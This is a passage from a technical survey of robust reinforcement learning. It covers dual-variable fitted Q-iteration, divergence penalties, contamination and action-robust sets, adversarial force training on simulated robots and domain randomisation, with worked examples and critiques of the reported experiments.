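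$$r+\gamma\bigl[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-\max(g(s,a)-V(s'),0)\bigr].$$

Any fixed $g$ gives targets whose mean is at or below the true robust value, so a network too simple to represent the best $\eta$ makes the learner too pessimistic. Overfitting makes it too optimistic. If every pair appears once in the log and $g$ is flexible enough to memorise the data, $g(s,a)$ becomes the value of the one recorded next state, and the bracket in the target equals $1-\rho$ times that value. In the running example, with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, these estimates average 7.2 instead of 7.0, which is the same bias that a total variation ball around a single sample produces. The method avoids this bias only if $g$ generalises across similar pairs.

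Panaganti and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions. The theorem assumes that the log covers the pairs any policy might visit, that the Q-functions can represent the result of a robust update, and that $g$ can approximate the best dual variable. The bound is of little use for runs of a practical size. With a discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.5 and a million transitions, its sampling-error term exceeds 130,000 even if the coverage constant and the logarithm both equal one, while the largest possible shortfall is 100 if rewards are at most 1.

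Panaganti and colleagues ran experiments on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. They trained on logs from the standard simulator, then changed its physical parameters and measured the total reward per episode. They chose the radius by grid search, settling on 0.5 for Cartpole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah.

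| Task | Change at test time | Ordinary fitted Q-iteration | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | Joint or motor setting changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On Cartpole, with a 40 per cent chance of a disturbed action, the robust version earned 75 per cent more reward and did about as well as a method that trains under several altered models. The robust version gained nothing when Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness changed, or when Half-Cheetah's damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues attribute this to logs that were not representative for those parameters.

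These simulators are deterministic, so each action leads to only one possible next state $s'$, and the worst case over a total variation ball with a fail state is $(1-\rho)V(s')$. When solved exactly, the robust update is therefore ordinary fitted Q-iteration with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. For Hopper that is $0.99\times0.5=0.495$, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of its size. The ordinary method in the comparison used 0.99, so part of the measured gain may come from a shorter planning horizon. Running the ordinary method at 0.495 would test this. The practical algorithm also chooses only among actions that resemble those in the logged data, which may explain why Hopper stays upright despite the short horizon.

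### A fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius

The duals for KL and chi-square balls include the second multiplier $\lambda$, and a network that outputs $\lambda$ is hard to train. The KL loss contains the term $\lambda e^{(\eta-V)/\lambda-1}$. If $\eta$ exceeds the next state's value $V$ by 10, this term equals 10 at $\lambda=10$ and about $10^{42}$ at $\lambda=0.1$. One such transition would outweigh all the others in the loss.

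Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, therefore fix $\lambda$ and charge nature for moving away from the nominal model, as Yang and colleagues had done with tables. Only $\eta$ remains, and a single network $g$ can learn it for a broad class of divergences by minimising the average of

$$\lambda f^\star\!\left(\frac{g(s,a)-V(s')}{\lambda}\right)-g(s,a).$$

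For each fixed $g$, one recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of this loss. The resulting bound again shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but how its constant depends on $\lambda$ differs between divergences. Panaganti and colleagues include in their comparison an earlier KL method whose bound contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\lambda}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. This factor is about 22,000 when $V_{\max}=100$ and $\lambda=10$.

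A penalty can produce a very different kind of caution from a ball. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total variation distance, and there is a fail state worth zero. Moving probability from a next state to the fail state then lowers the penalised objective only if that next state is worth more than $\lambda$, in which case the worst case moves all of it. The penalised worst case is therefore $\mathbb E_{p^0}[\min(V,\lambda)]$, the mean under $p^0$ with every value capped at $\lambda$. In the running example with $\lambda=8$, it is 6.6. A learner with this cap treats next states worth 9 and 90 as equally good.

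The cap also makes the dual network unnecessary in this case, since the constant $g=\lambda$ is always optimal. The second algorithm in the 2024 paper, which uses total variation, trains one anyway. This algorithm adds transitions from each new policy to the log, so the original log has to cover only what the best robust policy visits. The paper proves bounds for both algorithms but reports no experiments.

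### Test functions and a penalty on the weights

Zhou and colleagues objected that earlier work on large state spaces assumed a way of computing the robust update and paid too little attention to choosing sets that make the update easy to compute. In the fitted-Q methods, this assumption is the one about $g$. Zhou and colleagues designed two sets for which samples from the nominal model directly give an unbiased robust update.

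The first uses an integral probability metric. Suppose the value function is a weighted sum of features, $V_w(s)=\psi(s)^\top w$, with a first feature that always equals 1. The test functions are all weighted sums of the same features whose weight vectors have length at most one. Two distributions are then within $\delta$ of each other if their mean feature vectors are. Nature can move the mean feature vector by any $y$ of length at most $\delta$, except that it cannot change the constant feature. This changes the expected value by $y^\top w$, so the worst case is

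$$\mathbb E_{p^0}[V_w]-\delta\,\|w_{2:d}\|,$$

where $w_{2:d}$ contains every weight except the first. In the running example, a single feature with values 1, 0 and −1 represents the three next states as $V=5+5x$. At $\delta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 and the worst-case mean is 7.5. The penalty needs no search and no extra samples.

Like Roy and colleagues' proxy set, the formula allows negative probabilities. It is exact only if the radius is small and every next state has a positive nominal probability. A deterministic simulator does not meet the second condition, because it gives every next state but one a probability of zero.

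Another problem is that the penalty is the same for every state and action, so it does not change which action is best. It lowers all values by $\gamma\delta\|w_{2:d}\|/(1-\gamma)$, which changes only the weight of the constant feature. With linear features and one radius, the exact solution of these robust updates therefore gives the same policy as ordinary learning. The same is true of $\ell_p$ and MMD balls with equal radii, as long as they contain only valid distributions. Radii that differ between actions would change the policy, because it would favor actions with better-known outcomes.

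For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues extend the penalty to all the weights except the bias of the last layer. The penalty then no longer corresponds to a definite uncertainty set. In a network with standard ReLU units, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes the penalty but not the values. In their published training procedure, the penalty also uses the previous round's weights, so it lowers every target in a batch by the same amount, as in the linear case. Their results nevertheless favour the robust version. They suggest that regularising the weights may help the network train, which would be a different explanation from protection against a worst case.

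Their second set, called double sampling, gives a penalty that varies between actions. The simulator draws two next states, and nature shifts some weight from the better one to the worse one:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(s_1')+V(s_2')\bigr)-\delta\,\bigl|V(s_1')-V(s_2')\bigr|.$$

Earlier methods treated the gap between a two-sample worst case and the true worst case as a bias. Zhou and colleagues instead define the uncertainty set as the set whose worst case equals the average of the two-sample worst cases. In the running example at $\delta=\tfrac16$, this average is 7.5. The learner avoids actions with widely spread outcomes, as it would under a chi-square ball.

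They also return to the stability condition that Roy and colleagues used for linear features. For any f-divergence and any positive radius, some nominal model violates this condition. Double sampling satisfies it whenever $\delta<(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99. The experiments used $\delta=\tfrac16$, 33 times that bound.

Zhou and colleagues used both sets in an actor-critic method, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network chooses actions. They compared it with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker, over 30 training runs. The changes at test time included raising leg joint stiffness from 0 to as much as 50 and cutting the back motor's range to 30 per cent. The robust versions lost reward much more slowly than PPO as the changes grew, though double sampling scored slightly lower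 than PPO in the unchanged simulator. The choice of base algorithm can matter more than robustness. On Half-Cheetah, another standard method, SAC, scored above 14,000, while all the PPO-based methods stayed below 3,000.

They also trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, to drive to a target. At test time they added a random amount between 1 and 1.5 to its steering signal, which ranges from −2 to 2. The double-sampling policy reached the target every time, compared with 67.5 per cent for a method that adds noise to actions in training, 9 per cent for one that varies the simulator, and 0 per cent for PPO. In a second comparison, the policy with the weight penalty also reached it every time, compared with 13, 2 and 0 per cent for those three methods. The task has only two state variables and one action.

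Two methods from 2025 use the weight penalty in problems with constraints, such as a limit on energy use. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* uses Zhou and colleagues' critic to estimate robust values. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* adds the penalty to a network, fits a robust Q-function by linear regression, and reports better performance than an earlier method in less computing time. An equal deduction from all values does have an effect in these problems, because a constraint compares a value with a fixed limit. A lower worst-case value makes the constraint harder to meet and can rule out a policy.

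### Averaging over representative states

In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim and Autef (2019) handle continuous states without a neural network. They choose a finite number of representative states and store values only for those. The value of any other state is an average of the stored values, weighted by a kernel function, which here smooths values instead of defining an uncertainty set.

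Because the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, averaging never increases the difference between two value functions. The robust operator therefore remains a contraction and avoids the instability that can affect other linear approximations.

This method uses robustness for an unusual purpose, to guard against the error of approximating the real problem with representative states. This error remains even with a perfect simulator, and an ordinary planner may pick an action because the averaging overestimates its value. Lim and Autef define and solve a robust MDP on the representative states, then use the robust values to choose the best action in each original state. Earlier work had studied a simpler scheme that divides the states into groups with one value each. It showed that robust policies have a tighter performance bound than ordinary ones under this scheme because they are less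 sensitive to approximation errors. Lim and Autef extend this result to kernel averages, with a bound on the loss that depends on the limits of the approximation and the smoothness of the problem.

The practical algorithm uses a second kernel average to estimate the transitions from data, and a robustness parameter sets the degree of pessimism. It was tested on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, and on balancing two poles on one cart. Lim and Autef report that robust policies can significantly outperform ordinary ones, by a larger margin when the test model differs from the training model. The smoothness term fits the balancing task poorly because a tiny difference in angle decides whether a pole counts as fallen. The representative states must also cover the state space, which limits the method to problems with few state variables. A grid with ten points per variable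 needs 10,000 representative states for Acrobot's four variables and 100 billion for Hopper's eleven.

### Simulating the worst case during training

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the transitions it receives. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang and colleagues imitate the exponential tilting of a KL ball by resampling:

1. The agent takes an action, and the simulator draws $N$ possible next states.
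2. The method picks one of them with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s')/\kappa}$, where $v$ is the current value network and $\kappa$ sets the level of robustness.
3. The agent continues from that state, and any standard algorithm learns from the transition as if it were real.

In the running example, $\kappa=8.63$ corresponds to a KL radius of 0.1. With $N=2$ draws, the chosen next state is worth 7.41 on average. This average approaches the true worst case, 6.39, only as $N$ grows, so a small $N$ gives weaker protection than intended.

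Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between estimating the worst kernel and evaluating the policy under it converges to the robust value. Each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. The proof assumes exact values and a separate $\kappa$ for every state-action pair, chosen to put the tilted distribution on the edge of the ball. The experiments use one $\kappa$ for all pairs, so the radius depends on how much the next-state values differ. If the three values in the example were 1, 0.5 and 0, the same $\kappa$ would correspond to a radius of about 0.0007.

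In a small grid world with a cliff, the method learned to keep away from the edge, as the exact robust policy does. The larger tests used Cartpole, with Double DQN and PPO as base algorithms, and a simulated walker that has to stand, walk or run, with SAC and TD3. All training used one simulator with a fixed amount of random noise. At test time, Wang and colleagues changed the noise, masses, pole length and gravity for Cartpole, and the average action noise, joint damping, thigh length and torso length for the walker.

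The reported results are interquartile means, plotted as curves. On Cartpole, the method beat both the base algorithms and domain randomisation once conditions differed from those in training, even though domain randomisation had trained on variations of the parameter being tested. On the walker, it lost less reward than the base algorithms in most tests. On the running task, it lowered the score in the unchanged simulator. Using too few draws limited the gain, but adding more did not always help.

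Wang and colleagues note that these changes do not fit the KL set. The walker's noise enters only through its motors, so a longer thigh generally leads to next states that no KL ball includes. Changing the thigh length also affects all states at once, which violates rectangularity. The measured gains therefore show that training a policy to be cautious about one kind of change can help it handle another, but the convergence theorem does not predict how much.

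Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, avoid the need for repeated draws from the same state by learning a simulator. One network predicts a mean and a variance for each state variable at the next step and for the reward. A second, adversarial network receives this prediction and outputs a worse one. Its training minimises

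$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{adversarial}\,\|\,\text{learned})+\eta\,\mathbb E[r+\gamma V(s')],$$

where the expectation is over the adversarial predictions. Here $\eta$ is a fixed weight and not the dual variable. The agent then practises on transitions from the adversarial network. This is a model-based method, but it stores two networks instead of a transition table, so the memory objection does not apply.

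If the value rises by $b$ per unit of a state variable with predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is to lower that variable's mean by $\eta\sigma^2b$. Variables that the first network predicts with near certainty therefore barely move. A deterministic simulator would leave the KL set without a clear meaning, so Herremans and colleagues had to add random noise to the actions.

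The experiments used three training runs per task on an inverted pendulum, Hopper and Walker, followed by tests that changed the pendulum's mass, the robots' torso mass and friction, and the size of the action noise. The scores again appear only as curves. The robust version had a higher average score than its non-robust counterpart in most tests, and usually scored between ordinary methods and a method whose adversary can disturb the simulator directly. In Hopper, the adversary mainly made the torso rotate faster and the thigh and leg more slowly, which makes the robot harder to control. No theorem covers the full method. The KL term measures distance from the learned model, so errors in that model shift the centre of the set. A fixed $\eta$ again replaces a fixed radius.

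### Guarantees for continuous states

Work from 2025 and 2026 has relaxed some of the assumptions behind earlier guarantees, often at a high price in data.

*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) studies continuous states and actions, scaled to fit in a cube with $d$ dimensions. A network's training error is an average over the data, but the robust operator is a contraction only in the largest error at any point. The paper connects the two by assuming that values change smoothly and that the data have a density of at least $\epsilon$ everywhere. If the largest violation of the Bellman equation is $M$, smoothness keeps the violation above $M/2$ throughout a region around that point, with a volume of order $M^d$. The mean squared error must then be at least of order $\epsilon M^{d+2}$, which gives

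$$M\;\lesssim\;\left(\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

Hopper has eleven state variables and three motors, so $d=14$. Halving the guaranteed maximum error requires a mean squared error $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ times smaller. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of transitions, the learner needs 65,536 times as many. The argument gives an upper bound, and a trained network may do far better. But the exponent comes from controlling the error at every point of a high-dimensional space, so a sharper treatment of the uncertainty set would not remove it.

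Bounds with better rates exist for more restricted problems. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets for long-run average reward. Its methods need a number of samples that grows only as $\epsilon^{-2}$, where $\epsilon$ here is the target accuracy. In its actor-critic analysis, the worst-case distribution is chosen separately for each row of the transition table.

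## Easier perturbations: contamination, altered actions and simulator parameters

Researchers who use better estimators or dual networks keep the same uncertainty set and try to learn its worst case. Others choose a different perturbation, one whose worst case a learner can work out from ordinary samples. The single-sample estimates for total variation are exact for one such set, which is slightly smaller than the ball.

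### Contamination sets

Wang and Zou built their robust Q-learning on that smaller set, which comes from robust statistics. With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $R$ nature draws it from any distribution $q$ it likes:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\bigl\{(1-R)\,p^0+R\,q\;:\;q\text{ any distribution over states}\bigr\}.$$

Nature does best by putting all of $q$ on the state with the lowest value, so

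$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_p[V]=(1-R)\,\mathbb E_{p^0}[V]+R\,\min_{x}V(x).$$

Under contamination, nature takes the same fraction of probability from every next state, so the learner doesn't have to find out which states are best, as it does under total variation. The worst-case value is linear in the nominal probabilities, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the three-state example at $R=0.1$, the estimates average 7.2, which is the exact worst case ($0.9\times8+0.1\times0$).

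The learning rule is ordinary Q-learning with a different target. Wang and Zou write it for costs; for rewards it becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_xV(x)\Bigr),$$

where $V(x)=\max_{a'}Q(x,a')$. The learner stores only the Q-table, follows a single trajectory, and looks up the lowest value in the table at each step.

A distribution belongs to the contamination set exactly when every next state keeps at least a share $1-R$ of its nominal probability. In the example, nature changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19. The total variation ball also allows 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which cuts the best state's probability below the floor of 0.63 and lowers the mean to 7.0. Replacing a fraction $R$ of the probability moves a distribution by at most $R$ in total variation, so the contamination set lies inside the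 ball of the same radius, and the ball's worst case is at least as bad. Wang and Zou state this inclusion correctly but then wrongly call the total variation set the less conservative of the two.

They prove that the Q-table converges to the robust optimum for any discount factor below one, without the restrictive condition in Roy and colleagues' method. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is at most

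$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

which matched the best bound they knew of for ordinary Q-learning. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.1$, the first term is 100 million. Jiao and Li's later bound for total variation balls gives ten million at the same accuracy when the radius is 0.1. For small state spaces, then, the contamination set's remaining advantage is a much simpler algorithm.

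In a problem without a terminal state, the term $\gamma R\min_xV(x)$ does not affect which policy is best, because it is the same for every state and action. The robust policy is therefore the one ordinary Q-learning would find with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$, as with a total variation ball and a fail state in a deterministic simulator. The contamination set gives the agent no information about which states are more dangerous and only makes it more short-sighted. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.891, and the weight on a reward 50 steps ahead falls from 0.61 to 0.003.

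This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Wang and Zou trained on altered versions of Frozen Lake and CartPole, in which every action had a probability $p$ of sending the agent to a uniformly random state, and tested on the unaltered versions. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and its advantage grew as $p$ and $R$ increased. But the unaltered game lies outside the contamination set around the altered one, because every model in that set has some probability of random jumps and the unaltered game has none. A total variation ball of radius $p$ would contain it. A uniform jump also adds the same amount to every action's value. If the jumps apply in every state, the exact solutions of ordinary and robust Q-learning are therefore optimal policies for the unaltered game with discount factors of $\gamma(1-p)$ and $\gamma(1-p)(1-R)$ respectively, so the robust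 policy gives less weight to future rewards. Its advantage probably comes from how the two methods handle limited, noisy data or the ends of episodes.

A version of the algorithm for values built from a few features replaces the minimum over states with a smooth approximation. This shifts the exact robust values by at most $\gamma R\log S/((1-\gamma)\varrho)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $\varrho$ controls the sharpness of the approximation. The algorithm converges to a point where the gradient of its error measure is zero, which may not be the best solution. It only evaluates a given policy. Each update sums over all states, so the algorithm does not extend directly to continuous state spaces.

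### Keeping the jumps local

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that a contamination set lets the agent jump to any state in a single step. A gust of wind may push a drone in any direction, but only to somewhere nearby. Because the method plans for the worst case, a single terrible state anywhere can dominate every update. They also note that the worst case then contributes nearly the same amount to every update, wherever the agent is.

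Their remedy restricts $q$ to the neighbours of the current state, meaning all states that some action can reach from it with positive nominal probability. The target becomes

$$r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\min_{x\in\mathcal N_s}V(x),$$

where $\mathcal N_s$ is the set of neighbours. The last term now depends on the state, so the problem no longer reduces to a lower discount factor. Suppose the nominal probabilities in the example are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At $R=0.1$ the full contamination set gives a worst-case mean of 8.1. The restricted set gives the same 8.1 if another action can reach the worst state from here, and 8.6 if none can.

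The learner builds its list of neighbours by recording every next state it observes. Hwang and Hong prove the same sample bound as for the full contamination set, assuming each list includes the worst neighbour. They concede that the method is, strictly speaking, model-based, since the lists are partial knowledge of the transitions. In a grid world with 10,000 cells and four possible moves, the lists hold about 40,000 entries in total.

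Cliff Walking shows the difference between the sets. The agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff along the direct route. In training every move succeeds, and in testing a random action sometimes replaces the chosen one. Ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge. Hwang and Hong's method stayed farther away and performed better under the random actions, both here and on a version of Frozen Lake without slipping. Robust Q-learning with the full contamination set did not learn a safe route. In its exact solution, the same penalty applies at every step before the goal, so the shortest route remains the best one. Under the restricted set, the cliff is a neighbour of a cell beside it but not of a cell two rows away.

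With large state spaces, neither the lists nor the search for the worst neighbour is practical. Hwang and Hong therefore train a second, pessimistic agent to collect as much cost as possible. At every step both agents act from the same state, and the pessimistic agent's next state replaces the worst neighbour. Acting from the same state guarantees that this next state is a neighbour, but it requires a simulator that can try two actions from one state. They combine the idea with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and DDPG (an actor-critic method for continuous actions).

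The results with neural networks are weaker. The double-agent versions beat the ordinary ones under some perturbations of actions or physical parameters, but the ordinary ones sometimes did better without perturbations. Training the double-agent versions took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as training plain DDPG on three simulated robots. Hwang and Hong also built deep versions of the full contamination method, which learned poorly. Those versions used the worst value from a buffer of values stored during training, so outdated estimates may have contributed.

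When Hwang and Hong replaced the trained pessimistic agent with one that picks a neighbour at random, the resulting policies did about as well. They take this as evidence that their uncertainty set is stable even when the pessimistic agent is poor. The result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from mixing in other nearby outcomes, whether or not they are the worst ones.

### An adversary that alters actions

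Tessler and colleagues let an adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. They define two criteria, each with a single parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under the probabilistic criterion, the agent's action is carried out with probability $1-\alpha$, and the adversary chooses the action otherwise. Under the noisy criterion, which needs continuous actions, the environment always receives the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the effect of extra weight.

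Under the probabilistic criterion the value of a state is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_aQ(s,a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q(s,b).$$

The adversary's best action does not depend on what the agent does in that state, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, and some deterministic policy is optimal. Under the noisy criterion, randomising can help. Suppose a one-step task has actions between −1 and 1, and the reward is the absolute value of the action that reaches the environment. At $\alpha=0.1$, an agent that always plays 1 earns $0.9-0.1=0.8$ against an adversary that plays −1. An agent that chooses between 1 and −1 by tossing a fair coin earns 0.9 on average against any adversary that cannot see the result.

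Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic problem is a special case of a robust MDP. With probability $\alpha$, an adversary replaces the next-state distribution and the reward with those of another action, or mixture of actions, available in the same state. The uncertainty set for transitions lies inside Hwang and Hong's set, which lies inside the full contamination set, which lies inside the total variation ball. In the running example, suppose the worst alternative action leads to the same three next states with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, giving a mean of 3.5, and both actions earn the same immediate reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary lowers the mean from 8 to 7.55, compared with 7.2 for contamination and 7.0 for total variation.

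Restricting nature in this way removes the main obstacles to learning from samples. The agent can try the adversary's actions itself, so it can collect data on all of them. The Q-learning target contains only the Q-values of the observed next state, so it is linear in the nominal probabilities and one sample suffices. The designer also only has to choose $\alpha$, whereas a transition set requires a range of models. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction rules out protection against arbitrary perturbations.

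Their policy iteration for the probabilistic criterion alternates between two steps:

1. Fix the adversary's policy and find the agent's best response, which is an ordinary MDP.
2. Fix the agent's policy and let the adversary choose, in each state, the action with the lowest value under the current estimates.

Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. A softer version moves the adversary's policy only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new choice, and the factor becomes $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 690 rounds at $\eta=1$ and 6,900 at $\eta=0.1$. The softer version is useful because its second step follows the gradient of the value, and neural networks also learn by following gradients. For the noisy criterion, the second step is a game in every state, and following the gradient fails.

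The deep version builds on DDPG and trains an actor, an adversary and a critic. Tessler and colleagues tuned it on Hopper, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of actor to adversary updates, and three exploration methods. They trained each configuration five times and tested the final policies over 100 episodes at body masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best at $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in the settings could greatly affect the noisy version. They then fixed $\alpha=0.1$ and tested other tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, varying the robots' mass and the chance that a random action replaced the chosen one.

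In most tasks both versions beat plain DDPG, including when nothing had changed since training. On the inverted pendulum the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, perhaps because an adversary with that much control can stop the agent from ever balancing the pole.

The gain in the unchanged simulator suggests that robustness is not the only cause of the improvement. On Hopper, the probabilistic version outperformed the baseline even without the usual exploration noise, so the adversary's interference seems to help the agent explore. When Tessler and colleagues collected data without the adversary, the probabilistic version lost its advantage but the noisy version kept most of its own. Training the adversary more often than the actor made performance worse, although the theory predicts the same result for the probabilistic criterion. Their convergence proof assumes exact values, and they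 describe the neural-network version as a heuristic.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supplied the sample bounds that this work lacked. The setting is episodes of $H$ steps with small state and action spaces. The learner keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. With probability $1-\rho$ it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and with probability $\rho$ it acts as the adversary and takes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The gap between the two estimates at the starting state bounds how far the current policy can be from the robust optimum, so the user gets a guarantee along with the policy.

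To come within a small $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better even in ordinary MDPs, so this form of robustness requires essentially no extra data. But the algorithm stores transition counts. A model-free variant needs $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and the extra factor of $H^2$ is 10,000 at the $H=100$ used in the experiments.

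Liu and colleagues trained on Cliff Walking and the inverted pendulum with $\rho=0.2$. In the tests, either a random action or a fixed bad one (a step down in Cliff Walking, a push to the left for the pendulum) sometimes replaced the chosen action. Their method earned much more reward than a similar non-robust algorithm and learned faster than an earlier robust temporal-difference method. However, neither disturbance is the worst for the policy under test. Training this way also means deliberately taking bad actions a fifth of the time, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

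### Adversaries that push on a simulated robot

In a simulator, an adversary can do things the agent cannot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train one that pushes on chosen parts of the robot, such as Hopper's foot or the torso and feet of Half-Cheetah. They reason that a modelling error acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, a force acts on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. So designers who train against such forces don't have to list every parameter that might be wrong.

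The agent and the adversary receive opposite rewards and take turns training, each for some iterations while the other is held fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent would otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes. The maximum force serves as the radius. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning when this force is zero, and the task can become impossible when it is too large.

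Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. In the undisturbed simulator, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward than the baseline on Half-Cheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker, while the inverted pendulum was too easy to show a difference. They also report better performance when masses or friction changed at test time. As with action robustness, the higher reward without disturbance suggests that the adversary also improves the training itself. The method has no guarantee of convergence, because solving the game exactly is intractable and each side only approximates its best response.

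Wang and Zou compared the approach with their contamination method on Taxi, a small grid game, and let the adversary choose the next state with probability $R$. Their method reached a higher reward with less variation. However, the test environment sent the agent to its lowest-valued state with a fixed probability, which is exactly the disturbance that contamination-based learning trains against, so the comparison is weak evidence about how either method would handle pushes on a robot.

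Later work has concentrated on keeping the adversary under control. In *UACER* (2025) the designers tune the force separately for each task and cap it to keep the agent's policy from collapsing. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, attribute the instability to the objective. An adversary that only wants to raise the agent's cost can always push harder, and it may learn faster than the agent. They instead reward it for the ratio

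$$\frac{\text{expected discounted cost}}{\text{expected discounted squared force}}.$$

For a fixed adversary, the agent's learning direction does not change. The adversary now gains from a larger force only if the cost rises by a greater percentage than the squared force. For example, pushing 10 per cent harder raises the squared force by 21 per cent, so the cost has to rise by more than 21 per cent.

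The adversary could raise this ratio, as written, without limit by shrinking its force toward zero, because the cost would stay positive. Each episode starts from a random position that the agent has to correct, even when there is no force. The implementation avoids the problem by adding 1 to the averages that scale the two terms. Lee and Lee say that their objective gives no formal robustness guarantee.

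They tested it on two pendulum tasks. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, their method had the lowest cost at every force level, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. On the single pendulum, the advantage was smaller. Both tasks are much simpler than controlling the walking robots in the 2017 experiments.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test, which freezes the trained agent and trains a new adversary to defeat it. A policy that has adapted only to its old adversary should fail this test, but a fragile policy can still pass if the new adversary is weak.

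### Random simulator parameters

Domain randomisation, the most common approach in robotics, has no adversary. It draws new simulator parameters for each training episode and trains one policy on all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists masses, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor noise, and outside disturbances as common choices. Any standard learning algorithm works, since every episode is an ordinary one. A drawn mass applies to the whole episode, so the method handles an unknown quantity that affects every state at once, which rectangular sets cannot represent.

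Domain randomisation maximises the average result over the parameters, not the worst. Suppose one policy earns 100 at nine of ten equally likely masses and 0 at the tenth, while another earns 80 at all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first policy, which averages 90, whereas a robust MDP over the same ten masses selects the second.

The difference matters most when there are safety limits. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with two actions in which the action with the higher reward meets a cost limit in training but exceeds it in reality. Domain randomisation always picks that action, whatever distribution it trains on and however close the simulators are to the real environment.

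Choosing the ranges is as hard as choosing a radius. Wide ranges can make a policy cautious and less precise even on the nominal robot, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Early users picked wide uniform ranges by hand. Newer methods fit the distribution to recordings from the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that these methods transfer better in experiments, but that no one had proved that the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as data accumulate. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) found that all known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, while most robot controls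 are continuous.

All of this requires control over the simulator. Domain randomisation sets the simulator's parameters, and *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) credits much of the method's success to running many randomised copies in parallel. Adversarial training applies forces in the middle of an episode. A learner with only a log of transitions can do neither, but it can still use the contamination update, which needs only those transitions.

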